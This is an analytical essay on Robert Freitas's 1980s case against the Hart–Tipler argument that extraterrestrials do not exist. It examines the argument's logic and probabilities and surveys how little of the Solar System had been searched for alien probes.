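# Robert Freitas's argument that there is no Fermi paradox

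## The argument Freitas set out to refute

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the expectation that extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI) is common and the lack of any sign of it. ETI means any technological species that did not originate on Earth, or its machines. The Milky Way has roughly a hundred billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun, and a civilization able to travel between them, even slowly, would have had time to reach them all. Some scientists have concluded from the absence of visitors that ETI does not exist. In three texts published from 1983 to 1985, Robert Freitas, a researcher in California who had designed a starship and searched for alien probes, argued that this conclusion does not follow and that there is no paradox.

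### Fermi's lunch and the name

The physicist Enrico Fermi never published anything on the subject. He asked a question over lunch at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and for decades the story circulated as hearsay. Heppenheimer (1979), in *Toward Distant Suns*, placed it at a dinner party in 1943. In 1984 Eric Jones, who worked at Los Alamos, wrote to Fermi's three surviving lunch companions: Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. Their letters appear in Jones (1985), *Where Is Everybody?* Konopinski remembered talk of flying saucers on the walk to lunch, and a *New Yorker* cartoon of little green men stealing the city's trash cans. Jones found the cartoon in the issue of May 20, 1950, which puts the lunch in that summer.

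All three men recalled Fermi asking where everybody was. Teller and York remembered the question coming out of nowhere, and both said that everyone at the table knew he meant extraterrestrials. Konopinski remembered that Fermi's wording made them laugh. York thought Fermi went on to estimate the chances of Earthlike planets, of life and of high technology, and concluded that we ought to have had visitors "long ago and many times over". York also thought Fermi then suggested that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that civilizations might die out before they manage it, but he warned Jones that he was hazy about these last remarks. Teller remembered hardly any follow-up beyond a comment about how far away extraterrestrials might be, and none of the three remembered Fermi saying that they do not exist.

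Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, traced the first printed use of the phrase "Fermi paradox" to a March 1977 paper by David Stephenson. Stephenson put it in single quotation marks, which he later described to Gray as "an apology for using a short convenient two word label". He used the label for a question to which, he wrote, the astrophysicist Michael Hart had already given the simplest answer, that humanity is the first intelligent species in the Galaxy. Gray argues that the so-called paradox is really Hart's argument under Fermi's name.

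### Hart's argument from absence

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, started from the observation that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now, which he labeled "Fact A". He allowed that visitors may have come in the past, but held that none stayed to settle. He argued that any intelligent species elsewhere in the Galaxy would eventually have learned to cross space and would have settled one star system after another, much as humans spread over the Earth. Since no such species is here, he concluded that none exists.

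Hart conceded that the argument is incomplete in this loose form, since something else might explain Fact A. He spent most of his paper trying to eliminate the alternatives, which he sorted into four groups meant to cover every plausible one.

*Physical explanations* hold that interstellar travel is infeasible. At a tenth of the speed of light, a one-way trip to the nearby star Sirius takes 88 years, but the crew might hibernate, or live for millennia, or raise several generations on board. Fuel worried Hart no more than time did. A ship of mass $M$ moving at that speed has a kinetic energy of about $0.005\,Mc^2$. Fusing a mass $F$ of hydrogen into helium releases about $0.007\,Fc^2$, and Hart assumed that a third of this would end up as motion. Then

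$$0.005\,M = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.007\,F), \quad\text{so}\quad F \approx 2.14\,M.$$

Ship and fuel together come to $3.14\,M$. But the ship must also carry fuel for braking, so the factor of 3.14 applies twice, and the total at departure is a little under $10\,M$. The fuel weighs about nine times as much as the ship, which Hart considered a rather modest requirement.

*Sociological explanations* hold that the aliens chose not to come, or are in no position to choose. Perhaps they prefer spiritual contemplation, blew themselves up soon after discovering atomic energy, or keep the Earth as a wildlife preserve. Hart replied that any such explanation must hold for every species in the Galaxy at every date. A taste for contemplation might explain why the inhabitants of one planet stayed home in 600,000 BC, but it must also explain why they did so in 599,000 BC and at every later date. An explanation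 that works for 90% of civilizations leaves the other 10% free to colonize. Hart also objected that nobody had proposed a way to test any of these ideas.

*Temporal explanations* hold that the aliens are still on their way. To estimate how long the trip would take, Hart imagined a species that sends expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, and whose colonies later send out expeditions of their own. Without pauses between voyages, the frontier would advance at a tenth of the speed of light and cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that time. So any civilization that set out more than about 2 million years ago should be here by now. The Galaxy is some 10 billion years old, or 5,000 such periods. If the aliens are still in transit, the first starfaring species must have taken about 5,000 periods to appear, and humans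 must have followed within one more. Hart thought this possible in theory but highly unlikely.

Hart also considered the idea that aliens have already come to Earth. If they first arrived within the last 5,000 years, the coincidence with our own space age is even more remarkable. If they came 50 million years ago and left, another sociological theory is needed to explain why nobody else has arrived and stayed since. Hart set aside the claim that aliens are here now in UFOs because it denies Fact A rather than explaining it.

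He concluded that we are very probably the first civilization in our Galaxy. A few others might exist that never took up interstellar travel, but their number "should be small, and could well be zero". So an extensive search for their radio messages, he wrote, "is probably a waste of time and money".

Hart's argument depends heavily on his requirement that any rival explanation cover every civilization at every time. His own claim about what aliens would have done rests on human history alone. He acknowledged this and said he did not offer that history as proof that all extraterrestrials must behave as we have. Freitas later challenged Hart's claim about alien behavior.

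### Tipler's machines

Hart's colonists were living beings, and he mentioned robots only in passing, as possible crew. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced the colonists with machines. The biologist Ornstein (1982) wrote in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* that Tipler did this because humanoid travelers would be fragile and costly to support.

Tipler had in mind a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on to other stars. He took the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann's theoretical "universal constructor", a machine that can build other machines, including copies of itself. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, quotes Tipler's premise that any species engaging in interstellar communication would "eventually develop a self-replicating universal constructor". Tipler argued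 that with a constructor of roughly human intelligence, a species could use present-day rockets to explore or colonize the Galaxy in less than 300 million years. That is far slower than Hart's wave of colonists, but still only about 3% of the Galaxy's age.

The home civilization has to build only the first few probes. Freitas (1983) calculated in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System* that if each probe makes ten copies, eleven generations would produce $10^{11}$ probes, about one for every star in the Galaxy. The senders need not survive for this to happen, provided that the machines keep working.

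This is why a single such civilization would be enough. Suppose that $N$ civilizations arise, and that each independently has a probability $p$ of launching self-replicating probes. The probability that none of them ever does is $(1-p)^N$. With 10,000 civilizations and a one-in-a-thousand chance for each, that is less than one in 20,000. So the more civilizations an optimist about ETI believes there are, the harder it is to believe that none of them launched probes. But this calculation assumes independence, so it doesn't apply if some common cause stops every civilization, or nearly every one.

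Hart's Fact A concerns the Earth, but probes might stop anywhere, so Tipler needed the broader claim that they are absent from the whole Solar System. He treated this as obvious. In a later restatement, *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), he called it an "undeniable fact" that extraterrestrial beings "are not obviously present on our planet, or in our solar system". Absence from the Earth is much easier to check than absence from the whole Solar System. Gray notes that by 1981 Tipler was also arguing that humans are probably the only intelligent species in the Universe, a wider conclusion than Hart's.

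The combined inference, now often called the Hart–Tipler argument, is that ETI do not exist, because if they did, they or their machines would already be here.

### A senator takes it up

The argument reached the US Congress within a year or so. NASA had been funding design studies for a radio search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) since 1975. In 1978 Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin gave the program one of his "Golden Fleece" awards for wasting public money, and Congress cut the $2 million that NASA had requested. NASA continued the work on a much smaller budget. On July 30, 1981, Proxmire proposed an amendment to end that work too.

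Cosmic Search's *Letters* (1982) reprinted his speech. He gave four reasons, and the second was that there is "an excellent chance that extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist". He relied on a magazine article, Tipler (1981), *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, and summarized its central point accurately enough: beings capable of interstellar communication would have developed interstellar travel and would already be in our Solar System. His other reasons were the cost, which he put at $50.9 million or more over ten years, the great age of any message we might receive, and what the spending would signal to taxpayers. Senators from both parties accepted the amendment without opposition, and new federal money for SETI stopped on October 1.

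Tipler gave Proxmire a scientific reason to expect the search to fail. But Proxmire had attacked the program three years before Tipler's article appeared, and his objections to the cost did not depend on whether aliens exist, so saying that Tipler killed the program would overstate his role.

Congress restored the funding for fiscal year 1983, after the astronomer Carl Sagan went to see Proxmire. According to Stephen Garber's chapter in NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015), Sagan persuaded him of the program's scientific merits. But Louis Friedman of the Planetary Society, who attended one of the meetings, wrote that the senator was never wholly convinced but agreed to look the other way. Broderick (2005) reposted Friedman's letter in *Proxmire has gone to the Golden Fleece in the sky*.

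### Freitas and his three texts

Freitas had already designed a probe of the kind that Tipler's argument requires when he joined the dispute. In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980), he started with Project Daedalus, the British Interplanetary Society's plan for an uncrewed ship that would fly past another star, and worked out what the ship would need in order to copy itself. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the ship delivers a 443-ton "seed" to a distant planetary system, where robots mine the moons and atmosphere of a planet like Jupiter. The seed doubles itself about every 54 years until it has grown into a large factory. The factory then builds new ships, each weighing 107,000 tons before fueling and carrying its own seed, and launches them toward other stars.

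Freitas and Merkle also say that Tipler took up the idea without mentioning the earlier work, an omission they call inadvertent and say he later corrected. Freitas is an interested party on that point. His design shows that he did not think self-replicating probes far-fetched, but he rejected what Tipler inferred from their absence.

Freitas had also searched for probes himself. In *Comparison Of Reproducing And Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies For Galactic Exploration*, Valdes and Freitas (1980) mention a preliminary photographic search they had made around the Earth–Moon libration points L4 and L5. These points lie on the Moon's orbit, ahead of and behind the Moon, and a small object can stay near them with little course correction. By 1984 Freitas had carried out three searches, two for probes near the Earth and one for radio signals at an unusual frequency.

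Freitas developed his reply to Hart and Tipler over three texts. The November 1983 paper, in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*, is mainly about what telescopes and spacecraft could have detected by then, in the Solar System and the wider Galaxy, and what they would have missed. He set UFO reports aside and left the Earth out of his survey, so he was not disputing Fact A as Hart had worded it. His survey bears much more directly on Tipler's version.

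In August 1984 *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine* ran an article by Stephen Gillett, who argued that the idea of a universe populated by aliens was untenable. Freitas (1984) replied in the September issue with a popular essay, *Fermi's Paradox: A Real Howler*. It covers much of the same ground as the 1983 paper, in a joking tone, and adds an objection to the logic of the inference.

The third text, Freitas (1985), *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, is a three-page paper in the planetary science journal *Icarus*. It names Hart and Tipler among its targets and begins with the logical objection, stated in formal terms. *Icarus* received the manuscript on June 25, 1984, and a revised version the following March. The magazine listed August 28 as the sale date for the issue after the one with Freitas's essay. The essay therefore reached readers first, but the journal probably already had the manuscript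 when the essay appeared, and the two are best read as one argument written for two audiences. The versions of all three texts on Freitas's website come from earlier drafts, and a notice on each warns that the published text may differ in substance.

Freitas held that the Hart–Tipler argument is invalid because "they should be here" is only a judgment of what is likely, and nobody can deduce that ETI do not exist just because something likely did not happen. He also held that the premise that they are not here is unsupported, because astronomers have examined only a tiny part of the Solar System closely enough to notice an alien probe.

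## Is the inference a logical fallacy?

Freitas first made his logical objection as a joke. In the magazine essay Freitas calculated that one pair of lemmings could have 134 million descendants in three years and leave standing room only on Earth in little more than six. Lemmings are also bold and travel far. So if lemmings exist, they should be all around us, and if they are all around us, we should see them. He had never seen one. Hence they are not here, and hence they do not exist. (The essay also has lemmings drowning themselves en masse every few years. That is a myth, but the joke works without it.)

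Freitas then applied the same steps to passenger pigeons. They are extinct, and the last known bird died in the Cincinnati zoo in 1914, but it would be absurd to infer that they never existed. In the case of interstellar colonists, he traced the error to the word "should", which he called a subjective judgment. "'Should' is not 'must'", he wrote, so nobody can infer from seeing no aliens that none exist.

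The lemming parody does not show that the inference is invalid. A counterexample to a form of argument must have true premises and a false conclusion. The parody's conclusion is false, but so is one of its premises. It assumes that lemmings, if they existed, would be in Freitas's back yard, but climate, predators and food supply keep them out of California. Freitas himself remarked that scientists can readily explain their absence. Hart could have accepted the parody and kept his conclusion, because he spent most of his paper arguing that nothing comparable holds back every starfaring civilization.

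The philosopher Elliott Sober gives a better counterexample in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*. If you draw a card at random from a normal deck, you will probably not get the seven of hearts, since the chance is 1 in 52. If you do get it, you cannot conclude that the deck was abnormal or the draw rigged. The premises are true and the conclusion may well be false, so Freitas was right that an argument of this form does not prove its conclusion.

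### The two schemes in the *Icarus* paper

In the *Icarus* paper, Freitas stated the objection formally. He let A stand for "ETI exist", B for "ETI are here" and C for "ETI are observed", and wrote the Hart–Tipler argument in two ways.

| | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | If A, then probably B | If A, then (probably B) |
| Premise | If B, then probably C | If (probably B), then (probably C) |
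| Premise | Not-C | Not-(probably C) |
| Conclusion | Not-B | Not-(probably B) |
| Conclusion | Not-A | Not-A |

Both schemes resemble modus tollens, the valid form "if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P", which requires a premise denying exactly what follows the "then". S1 is invalid because "probably C" follows its "then", but the premise meant to deny this is only "not C". The two statements can both be true, just as a day can be dry after an 80% forecast of rain.

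Freitas gave a slightly different reason, which was that "probably" lies outside the propositional calculus, the elementary logic of "if", "and" and "not". That alone would not make the argument invalid, because the propositional calculus also cannot account for valid arguments such as "All whales are mammals; this is a whale; so this is a mammal". S1 fails because of the mismatch between "not" and "not probably".

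S2 removes the mismatch by putting "probably" everywhere. Freitas rejected it too, because he held that the truth of not-(probably C) is indeterminate. This objection confuses whether the argument is valid with whether anyone is entitled to assert its premises. An argument is valid if its conclusion would have to be true whenever its premises were.

Still, he had good reason to doubt that premise. Astronomers report not-C, that they have seen no ETI, but this does not show that a sighting was improbable beforehand. Knowing the result of the search, one could call a sighting improbable and the premise true, but the rest of S2 must then be judged with the same knowledge. Given that nobody has seen any ETI, it is no longer true that ETI who are here have probably been observed. S2 looks convincing only if one judges the "if" premises by what was known before the search and the "not" premise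 by what is known after it.

### Is S2 valid after all?

The philosopher Costa-Leite (2022) replied in *Formalizing the Fermi paradox and combining consistent explanatory hypotheses* that S2 is valid and that only its premises are open to doubt. He argued that "probably" does not affect the logical form because it appears uniformly in S2. If p stands for "ETI exist", q for "probably B" and r for "probably C", the premises are "if p then q", "if q then r" and "not r". Two applications of modus tollens give "not p".

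He is right within the propositional calculus, but the substitution hides the argument's weak point. Without the word "probably", "not r" looks just like the astronomers' report that they have found nothing. That report supports "not r" if r means "ETI are observed", but the "if" premises then mean that ETI would certainly come here and that we would certainly notice them. Reading r as "ETI are probably observed" makes the premises more believable, but then the report does not establish "not r".

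There is also a deeper problem with treating "probably B" as a single proposition. Yalcin (2012), in *A Counterexample to Modus Tollens*, imagines an urn of 100 marbles. Forty are big, 30 of them red, and sixty are small, 10 of them red. Someone draws a marble at random and hides it under a cup. If the marble is big, it is likely red, since three in four big marbles are. The marble is not likely red, since only 40 of the 100 are. Yet it does not follow that the marble is not big, since there is a 40% chance that it is.

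S2 ends with the same step. Suppose there is an even chance that ETI exist, and a 75% chance that they are here if they do. Then "if ETI exist, they are probably here" is true, but "ETI are probably here" is false, because the overall chance that they are here is only 37.5%. By S2's reasoning, we would conclude that ETI do not exist, although we assumed an even chance that they do and have learned nothing since.

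Philosophers disagree about whether Yalcin's case refutes modus tollens. Stojnić (2016), in *One's Modus Ponens*, writes of an "alleged failure" of the classical rules. Yalcin considers two defenses of the rule. One is that "likely" changes its meaning between the two sentences, and the other is that the conditional means "probably, if the marble is big, it is red". Either defense would preserve modus tollens, but S2 would still fail because the marble under the cup may be big. So Freitas was right to reject S2, though not for the reason he gave.

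What does follow from such premises is a ceiling. For any A and B,

$$P(A) \le \frac{P(B)}{P(B \mid A)},$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the probability of B if A is true. With Yalcin's marbles the ceiling on "big" is 0.4 divided by 0.75, or about 0.53. If ETI would almost certainly be here and almost certainly are not, the ceiling on their existence is low. That is much of what Hart and Tipler wanted, but it is a matter of degree.

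### The diagram

Freitas supported his verdict with an Euler diagram, in which circles stand for sets of possibilities. He drew C inside B and B inside A. Some of A lies outside C because ETI could exist without anyone having observed them. He therefore concluded that not-C cannot imply not-A.

The nesting is correct. If we observe ETI here, they are here, and if they are here, they exist. But Hart and Tipler relied on the reverse claims, that existing ETI would be here and that ETI who were here would be noticed. If those claims held without exception, the three circles would coincide. By drawing C smaller than A, Freitas assumed that the claims have exceptions, which the diagram was supposed to show.

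Hart and Tipler could concede some exceptions, because their argument only requires that the region of A outside C be very improbable. Euler diagrams can't show how probable a region is, so this one rules out a strict proof but not a strong probabilistic argument.

### Costa-Leite's version of the paradox

Costa-Leite also argued that Freitas had attacked the wrong target. An argument that ETI do not exist, he wrote, is one proposed solution to the Fermi paradox. The paradox itself is a clash among three statements:

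1. ETI exist.
2. If ETI exist, they are detectable.
3. ETI are not detectable.

These three statements do contradict one another, but the only evidence for the third is that nobody has detected ETI. Costa-Leite notes that something can be detectable without anyone having detected it, and he defines "detectable" as a matter of logical possibility, which is a very weak requirement. But he then treats "not detected" as if it meant "not detectable". ETI could exist and be detectable but remain undetected, just as lost keys can be findable before anyone finds them. If we replace "detectable" with "detected" in statements 2 and 3, the three statements still contradict one another, but statement 2 becomes "if ETI exist, we have detected them", which is what Freitas denied.

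Costa-Leite mentions Fitch's knowability paradox as a possible bridge between the two ideas. The paradox is a proof that if every truth can be known, then every truth is already known. The proof relies on the assumption that every truth can be known, so the narrower claim that ETI are detectable is not enough.

Costa-Leite then says that the paradox can be solved only by showing that ETI do not exist, which he thinks impossible, or by detecting them. He classes the zoo hypothesis, on which aliens deliberately leave us alone, as an explanation that does not remove the contradiction. But one can also remove it by rejecting the statement that ETI are detectable if they exist. The zoo hypothesis does that, and so does Freitas when he argues that a small, silent probe would escape our instruments. Costa-Leite calls it trivially true that things can exist without anyone detecting them, so it is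 hard to see why he leaves this option out.

The July 2026 preprint *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* likewise treats the paradox as a problem about our ability to detect ETI and sets up a logical framework for it. It then proposes that we cannot detect advanced civilizations because they have undergone "unconstrained transcension". In the older transcension hypothesis that Costa-Leite describes, such civilizations leave the visible universe by withdrawing into black holes or "inner space". If anything like this is true, the premise that existing ETI are detectable is false for the most advanced of them.

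### The argument in probabilities

Freitas thought that reasoning with probabilities could not fix any problem with the word "probably". He wrote that there are no statistical data on ETI, so any probabilities for A, B and C would be a priori and could not serve as tests of truth in formal logic. He added that to demand more would be to claim that whatever is probably so is necessarily so.

This rules out any attempt to turn the Hart–Tipler argument into a deductive proof. But probability theory can also be used to work out how far someone should revise their initial beliefs on learning something new, and that calculation does not need statistics on alien civilizations. If the lack of data made all such reasoning worthless, people who think that ETI probably exist could not rely on it either.

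Sober shows how to do it, though he first warns, in Freitas's favor, that modus tollens has no counterpart for probabilities. A theory may still be probably true even if we observe something it makes very improbable, and the observation need not even count against it. Sober borrows an example from the statistician Richard Royall. A valet brings you one of two urns. In one, 2% of the balls are white, and in the other only 0.0001% are. You draw a white ball. That was unlikely if you have the 2% urn, but far less likely if you have the other, so the draw is evidence that you have the 2% urn. Sober concludes that evidence favors whichever of two hypotheses made it more probable.

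Sober was criticizing advocates of intelligent design, who argue that evolution makes complex organs improbable but do not work out how probable a designer would make them. Hart and Tipler are in a better position because their rival hypothesis makes a definite prediction. Setting aside false sightings, the probability of observing no ETI is 1 if none exist. It is lower if they do exist, provided there was any chance of their being here and of our noticing them. So by Sober's standard, the absence of sightings is always some evidence against ETI, and its strength depends on how far that second probability falls below 1.

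Let $a$ be the probability that ETI exist, as judged before looking. Let $b$ be the probability that they are here if they exist, and $c$ the probability that we observe them if they are here. The probability that they exist and we see them is $abc$, so the probability that we see nothing is $1-abc$. The probability that they exist and we see nothing is $a(1-bc)$. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that ETI exist, given that we see none:

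$$P(A \mid \text{not-}C) = \frac{a(1-bc)}{1-abc}.$$

The table shows some illustrative values.

| $a$: ETI exist | $b$: here if they exist | $c$: observed if here | ETI exist, given no sighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.00001 | 0.499998 |

Someone who starts at even odds and thinks that ETI would very likely be here and very likely be noticed should lower their probability that ETI exist to about 16%. Someone who agrees about everything except how well we have searched, and puts $c$ at one in 100,000, should hardly change their mind. They accept the same logic and disagree only about $c$. Freitas's case for a very low value rests on how little of the Solar System astronomers had examined. A low $b$ has the same effect, because only the product $bc$ matters. If ETI would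 almost never come here, even a perfect search of the Solar System would reveal little about whether they exist.

Freitas also inferred that a kind of ETI doesn't exist because we don't see it, where he thought $bc$ was close to 1. In the essay, he ruled out large civilizations that plunder whole galaxies, because "their rapacity means they must be visible" and we don't see them.

The formula also helps answer Freitas's objection that uncertain premises destroy the inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives a theorem that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, where a statement's uncertainty is one minus its probability. The version of the argument without "probably" has three premises: if ETI exist they are here, if they are here we observe them, and we observe none. With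 $a=0.5$ and $b=c=0.9$, the first two premises start with uncertainties of 0.05 and 0.045. When we look and see nothing, these rise to about 0.084 and 0.076, because a failed search is also some evidence that ETI stay away or escape notice. Their sum is 0.16, the same figure as in the table, so the conclusion that there are no ETI still has a probability of 84%.

The model crudely treats "ETI exist" as a single possibility, whether the Galaxy has one civilization or 10,000. Suppose each civilization has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of sending probes here. Then $b$ is about 0.01 with ten civilizations and over 0.9999 with 10,000. If $c$ is 0.9, seeing nothing cuts the odds of 10,000 civilizations, relative to none, to about a tenth of their previous value, but lowers the odds of ten, relative to none, by less than 1%. So even a thorough search that found nothing would count mainly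 against large numbers of civilizations, unless some common cause stops all of them from sending probes.

The starting value $a$ also matters. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that a proper treatment of the scientific uncertainties makes it "not at all unlikely" that we are alone in the Milky Way, or even in the observable universe, even before considering the lack of any sign of other civilizations. It then updates on that lack and finds a substantial probability that we are alone. Freitas took the lack of data as a reason not to use probabilities at all, whereas *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* includes the resulting uncertainty in its calculation.

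### Is it a paradox?

Thirty years after Freitas, Gray also denied that there is a paradox, and cited Freitas as having done so earlier. In Gray's view the Hart–Tipler argument is a reductio ad absurdum, in which one assumes that technological extraterrestrials exist, deduces that they must be here, observes that they are not, and rejects the assumption. A reductio disproves its assumption only if its other premises are true. Gray listed four other premises of this argument: that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the Galaxy quickly, that the Earth would be among the worlds they colonized, and that the colonized state would last for many millions or billions of years. If any of these is doubtful, we cannot rely on $b$. On $c$, he pointed out that people two hundred years ago could have said "they are not here" about dinosaurs.

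Gray concluded that the argument "can not be valid". Like Freitas, he used the word loosely, since a reductio with doubtful premises is still valid in form. But he correctly identified the unproved premises as the fault.

The astronomer Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, replied that a puzzle in physics can deserve the name "paradox" without being a logical contradiction. One of his examples is Olbers' paradox. If the universe were infinite, eternal and evenly filled with stars, the night sky would be bright, but it is dark. A dark sky is not self-contradictory, but it showed that at least one of those assumptions was wrong, though they had once seemed reasonable.

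*A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) states the paradox in the same way, using four assumptions. The first is that we are not the only technological civilization in the Galaxy. The second is that we are typical, and in particular not the first. The third is that interstellar travel is not too difficult for civilizations slightly ahead of ours, and that some have begun to colonize the Galaxy. The fourth is that colonization takes only a small fraction of the Galaxy's age. Together these imply that "they should be here", so if they are not here, at least one assumption is false. Hart and Tipler rejected the first, but logic alone does not favor rejecting it over the others. The third is also a substantial assumption, because it includes the claim that some civilizations have already started colonizing.

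Ćirković also argued that Gray had defined the puzzle too narrowly by limiting it to the absence of visits to the Solar System. The wider puzzle, often called the Great Silence, is that we have detected no trace of ETI anywhere we have looked. He thought this puzzle had grown more serious, partly because Charles Lineweaver calculated in 2001 that the median age of Earthlike planets in the Milky Way is about 6.4 billion years. Other civilizations would then have had an average head start of almost 2 billion years.

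Ćirković called the silence "incompatible" with the existence of many civilizations that have the abilities we usually assume. That is too strong because, as Freitas pointed out, civilizations that would probably be noticeable might still have gone unnoticed. But Ćirković is right that a paradox need not be a proof. Freitas's title holds if "Fermi paradox" means a proof that ETI do not exist. If it means a conflict between expectation and observation, its force depends on how secure each of them is. Anyone can confirm that the night sky is dark, but Freitas's second objection was that nobody had confirmed that the Solar System is free of alien probes.

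## How much of the Solar System has been searched?

How thorough a search must be depends on the size of the object sought. In *If They Are Here, Where Are They?*, Freitas (1983) settled on a probe 1 to 10 meters in size. He imagined a machine that parks near the Earth, watches it for a very long time and reports home. It would need a telescope 3 to 30 meters wide to recognize signs of intelligence on the ground from a distance between 70,000 kilometers and that of the Moon. It would have to be at least 0.2 to 20 meters across to survive meteoroids for 100,000 to a million years. Its antenna could be anywhere from a centimeter to 30 meters in size. The round figure of 1 to 10 meters roughly suits all these wide ranges.

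The assumed probe size may be too large. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, point out that human technology keeps shrinking and that a lighter probe needs less fuel to travel between stars. If alien probes are a few millimeters across, the estimates below overstate how well we have searched.

### Freitas's estimate

Freitas treated the Solar System as a sphere reaching out to Pluto, with a volume of 260,000 cubic astronomical units. An astronomical unit (AU) is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun. His figure matches a sphere with a radius of 39.5 AU, Pluto's average distance from the Sun. Because Pluto's orbit is elongated, a sphere enclosing all of it would have almost twice the volume.

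Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, and fainter objects have larger numbers. The naked eye reaches about magnitude 6. By Freitas's account, observers in the early 1980s had covered the whole sky to about magnitude 14, the Palomar sky survey reached 21, and the best telescopes reached 24. Suppose an object of radius $R$ reflects a fraction $p$ of the sunlight that falls on it. If it is fully lit, at distance $r$ from us and about as far from the Sun as we are, its magnitude is roughly

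$$m \approx -26.7 + 5\log_{10}\frac{r}{R} - 2.5\log_{10} p.$$

Freitas wrote that astronomers could detect a mirror-bright 10-meter object out to about 0.01, 0.25 and 1 AU at the three limits. The formula gives those distances if 10 meters is the object's radius and the object reflects all the light that reaches it. At best, astronomers could have found such an object within 1 AU of the Earth, a volume of about 4 cubic AU. That leaves 99.998% of the space unexplored, which Freitas rounded up to "at least 99.999%".

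This was a very generous estimate of what astronomers could see. A probe 10 meters across that reflects a tenth of the light, as a darkish asteroid does, fades to magnitude 24 at only 0.15 AU, and a 1-meter probe does so at 0.015 AU. Those distances cover about one part in 20 million and one part in 20 billion of the search volume. Freitas gave a "more realistic" range of $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-11}$.

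His figures for surfaces need more correction. In the 1985 paper, Freitas wrote that cameras had covered less than 10% of the Earth, 1% of the Moon, 0.1% of Mars and almost none of Venus at a resolution of 1 to 10 meters, for a total of 50 million square kilometers. Nearly all of that area is on the Earth, but the two earlier texts give the same total for the Solar System without the Earth. The 1985 percentages imply only about half a million square kilometers outside the Earth.

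| | Freitas, 1983 | Freitas, 1984 | Freitas, 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space within reach of telescopes | 4 cubic AU | 1 cubic AU | out to 0.01–1 AU |
| Space unexplored | 99.999% | 99.9999% | 99.999% |
| Total surface (km²) | 100 billion | 100 billion | 130 billion |
| Surface examined (km²) | under 50 million, without the Earth | under 50 million, without the Earth | 50 million, with the Earth |
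| Surface unexamined | 99.95% | 99.95% | 99.96% |

The total surface area is also misleading, because about 120 billion of the 130 billion square kilometers are the cloud tops of Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune, where nothing can land. Solid ground beyond the Earth covers roughly 1.1 billion square kilometers. Only half a million of those have been examined, which leaves 99.95% unexamined. The two errors therefore happen to cancel, and Freitas's percentage was about right for the places where a probe could sit.

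Freitas also asked whether we would notice if self-replicating probes had been built from material in the Solar System. Tipler had argued that no such machines have come, since the Solar System is still intact. But a fully fueled probe of Freitas's design has a mass of about $10^{10}$ kilograms, so building one for every star in the Galaxy, $10^{11}$ in all, would take $10^{21}$ kilograms, about the mass of the largest asteroid, Ceres. Freitas doubted that we could tell if one such asteroid were missing. He thought it more likely that each planetary system supplies a single generation of ten probes, which would take $10^{11}$ kilograms, about the mass of a 400-meter asteroid.

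The calculation assumes that the machines eventually stop copying themselves. Freitas accepted that machines that never stopped would have consumed the planets, and that our existence rules out such machines in the Solar System.

### Searches near the Earth

The fraction of space that astronomers have searched equals their chance of having found a probe only if the probe is equally likely to be anywhere. In *If They Are Here, Where Are They?* Freitas argued instead that a probe would station itself near the Earth, the only known site of life in the Solar System. If so, searching most of the 260,000 cubic AU would add little to the chance of finding one.

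Suppose there is a 20% chance that a probe would sit in one particular region near the Earth, and that searches there would have revealed half of such probes. Then $c$, the probability that we would have noticed a probe if one were here, is at least 0.1. That is thousands of times the share of the volume within reach, but still too small for the Hart–Tipler argument to work. Someone who starts at even odds that ETI exist, and thinks it 90% likely that they would be here if they did, should lower their estimate only to about 48% because we haven't noticed a probe.

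Even near-Earth space had been poorly searched. In the most thorough search, the astronomer Clyde Tombaugh and his colleagues took 15,567 photographs over five years in the 1950s, looking for small natural satellites. Freitas estimated that even on a generous reading, their search did not cover 90% of the region between 70,000 and 326,000 kilometers from the Earth.

Freitas and the astronomer Francisco Valdes made a preliminary search around L4 and L5, two of the most likely parking places, in August and September 1979 with a 30-inch telescope in California. They moved the telescope to follow the path of an object orbiting there, so that its light would build up in one spot on the film (Freitas and Valdes 1980, *A Search for Natural or Artificial Objects*). Each photograph combined two ten-minute exposures, shifted slightly so that a real object would leave a double image, which helped them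 rule out flaws in the film. They took 90 photographs, nine of them for calibration, and found nothing down to 14th magnitude. They concluded that no object as large as the Skylab space station and at least as reflective as the Moon was parked there, though each photograph showed very little of the sky.

Valdes and Freitas (1983), in *A Search for Objects near the Earth-Moon Lagrangian Points*, describe a second, much deeper search, using 137 plates they took in 1981 and 1982 with a 61-centimeter telescope at Kitt Peak in Arizona. Around L4, L5 and L3 (the point opposite the Moon), they reached magnitude 17 to 19, enough to show an object 1 to 3 meters across and as reflective as the Moon. Closer to the Moon, its glare raised the minimum size to between 3 and 30 meters, or about twice that for objects keeping pace with the Moon. At the Sun-Earth L2 point, four times as far away as the Moon,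 the minimum was 20 to 40 meters. Both men scanned every plate independently and found nothing.

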